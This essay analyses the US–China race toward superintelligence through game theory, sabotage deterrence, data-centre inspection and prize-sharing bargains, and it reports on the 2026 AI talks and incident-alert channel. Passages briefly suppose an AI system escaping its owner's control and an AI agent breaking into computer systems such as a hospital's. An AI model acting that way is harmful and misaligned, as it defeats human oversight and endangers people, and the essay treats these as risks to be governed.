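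A two-player game also leaves out everyone else. Tan counts the harm to society from a catastrophe as 2*D*, one *D* for each player, but about four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China.

Tan seems too pessimistic in doubting that smaller disasters would act as a warning. The prize for winning would remain, as Tan says, but a serious accident could convince each government that the other is now willing to stop, which would lower *r*. It could also raise their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which, unlike the cost, does not cancel out. A state that thinks it has only a 5% chance of keeping control of AGI has little to gain by deploying it first.

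He proposes two remedies: making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage, and having the winner share the prize with the loser. Sharing the prize is more promising between states, because no court can make a superpower pay damages.

### Does winning require too much luck?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of a race believe. Superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then argue that a race would be self-defeating, because the winner would have to get past three dangers:

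- **War.** For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence must be able to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would then have a strong reason to attack an American project before it was finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. It would also have to improve very suddenly, or rivals would keep up, and sudden progress is when control is likely to be hardest.
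- **Concentrated power.** The people in charge of such a system might no longer have to answer to voters or courts, so a race to protect democracy could end it.

The United States could avoid the first danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, or if it kept the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is nearly impossible at the necessary scale. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win the race themselves, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

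They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is the assurance game under another name.

This conclusion depends on how likely the dangers are. Suppose a government values a successful victory at 1, failure at 0 and mutual restraint at 0.5. If it has an independent 70% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.34, which is worse than mutual restraint. At 80% each, racing is worth 0.51, so the government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they have shown that racing is dangerous but not that every informed government would prefer restraint.

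The assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful. The United States badly misjudged the Soviet missile programme in the 1950s, although counting missiles was much easier than judging an unreleased AI system. A government that underestimates the dangers may race even if a better-informed one would not.

The argument is also narrower than many American politicians' worries about China. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a crash programme to build superintelligence from the more common aim of staying generally ahead in technology. If AI gradually makes an economy richer and an army more efficient, no country gets a sudden decisive advantage, so much of their case no longer applies, and neither does the claim that a country must win quickly or lose everything.

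### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert hacking, then bomb the state's computing facilities if that failed. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think the threat of it could deter a bid for dominance.

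Katzke and Futerman expect the same attacks but see them as a reason for a verified agreement. Relying on sabotage requires much less trust than an agreement does, because a government that can wreck its rival's project doesn't have to believe the rival's promises.

The biggest difficulty is knowing when to strike. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times, as Stafford and colleagues note. A bid for dominance through AI could be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because a company training a more capable commercial model may look much like a government trying to overpower its rivals. Suppose a rival makes a real bid in one year out of 20, and spies detect a real bid 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false, and a government that struck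 after every alarm would often attack an ordinary business.

The attacks could also start the war they are supposed to prevent, especially if the victim has nuclear weapons and can't tell how far the attacker will go. And the threat gives developers a reason to hide their work or spread it over many protected sites, which would make it harder for rivals to sabotage and for inspectors to check.

Sabotage can at best gain time, since it doesn't make anyone's AI safer. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

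### Could inspectors check the data centres?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they note that inspection has worked best for technologies like that. Today's frontier developers fit this description poorly, since they build their most capable systems for sale. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

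The largest sites would at least be easy to find. If each AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 chips in one place need 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings and the power lines. But if a developer spread the chips over 100 sites, each site would need only 1.4 megawatts and would look like an ordinary commercial data centre. It could cheat this way, although training across so many sites is slower and more complicated.

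Spot checks could work well for sites that a country has declared. Suppose inspectors visit a random 20 of 100 sites each month and always recognise a forbidden training run when they see one. If the run used one site, they would have a 20% chance of finding it in the first month and a 74% chance within six months. If it used five sites, the chance in the first month would be 68%.

None of this would reveal a secret site. To find one, governments would probably have to track where advanced chips go, which is easier while few companies can make them, but that may change. Bessent says China is trying to develop its own chips, and that Chinese buyers have therefore ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to import, though he thinks China is many years behind. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would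 miss some of what its developers use.

Inspectors also have to see enough to detect cheating without learning how to build a rival's models. They might check records of how much computing power each job used without examining the trained model. That would be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. Enforcing a limit on dangerous capabilities would require testing the model itself, which China and the United States would find much harder to accept from each other.

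### Paying a rival to hold back

A government might accept inspections in return for something valuable. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager, explores an exchange in which the leading state shares knowledge with a state that is behind in return for its agreement not to compete. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects them to check that they are not making weapons.

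The earlier example with *e* = 1 shows why both sides might agree. If the state that is behind builds the bold version, there is a 25% chance of disaster and each state has a 37.5% chance of winning. Suppose instead that it stops, the leader builds a version with a 1% risk, and the two share the benefits. Both do better than in the race if the state that stopped gets between 38% and 62% of the benefits. Both can gain because the race would destroy a quarter of the expected value, but the leader has to give up more than a third of the benefits.

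The leader must also worry about how its rival will use the knowledge. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The rival must worry that the leader will stop sharing once it is too far ahead to challenge. The two could reduce both risks by exchanging a little at a time, with each step depending on the result of the last inspection.

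This bargain would be hard to reach with China. Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no realistic hope of becoming leading nuclear powers, whereas China expects to compete for first place in AI. Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead.

Sharing only safety methods would be easier, since a method for monitoring AI doesn't necessarily help anyone build a stronger system. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives some reason for caution, because a safer technology can tempt a state to use a more powerful version. But in that model, the temptation does the least harm when enmity is high, because states are already taking large risks. The case for sharing safety methods with a hostile rival is therefore stronger than it first appears.

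### What the two governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued for the talks partly out of self-interest, because the talks could help Washington learn more about China's progress and weaknesses.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept limits on chip exports out of the talks. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced that they had agreed to create the alert system and continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

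The two countries describe their AI talks differently. The White House calls them the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders agreed to use that term. Chinese accounts, including Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), call them the China–US AI dialogue. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry also presents the first session as part of the two countries' trade consultations. This matters more than the name, because placing AI talks inside trade negotiations could expose them to tariff disputes.

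The accounts of the leaders' November 19 meeting in Shenzhen differ more. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control." VOA notes that no written statement contains the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check it, and that they have yet to decide which actions count as major.

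It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for November 27, and on November 24 Caixin still described it as forthcoming. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go further than anything the two governments are known to have done together. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

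The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it is unfinished. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the September announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

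Triolo also thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the American government about the Medicare breach. If an American system broke into a Chinese hospital and its developer took that long to report it, Chinese officials would probably discover the break-in themselves and have to guess whether it was deliberate.
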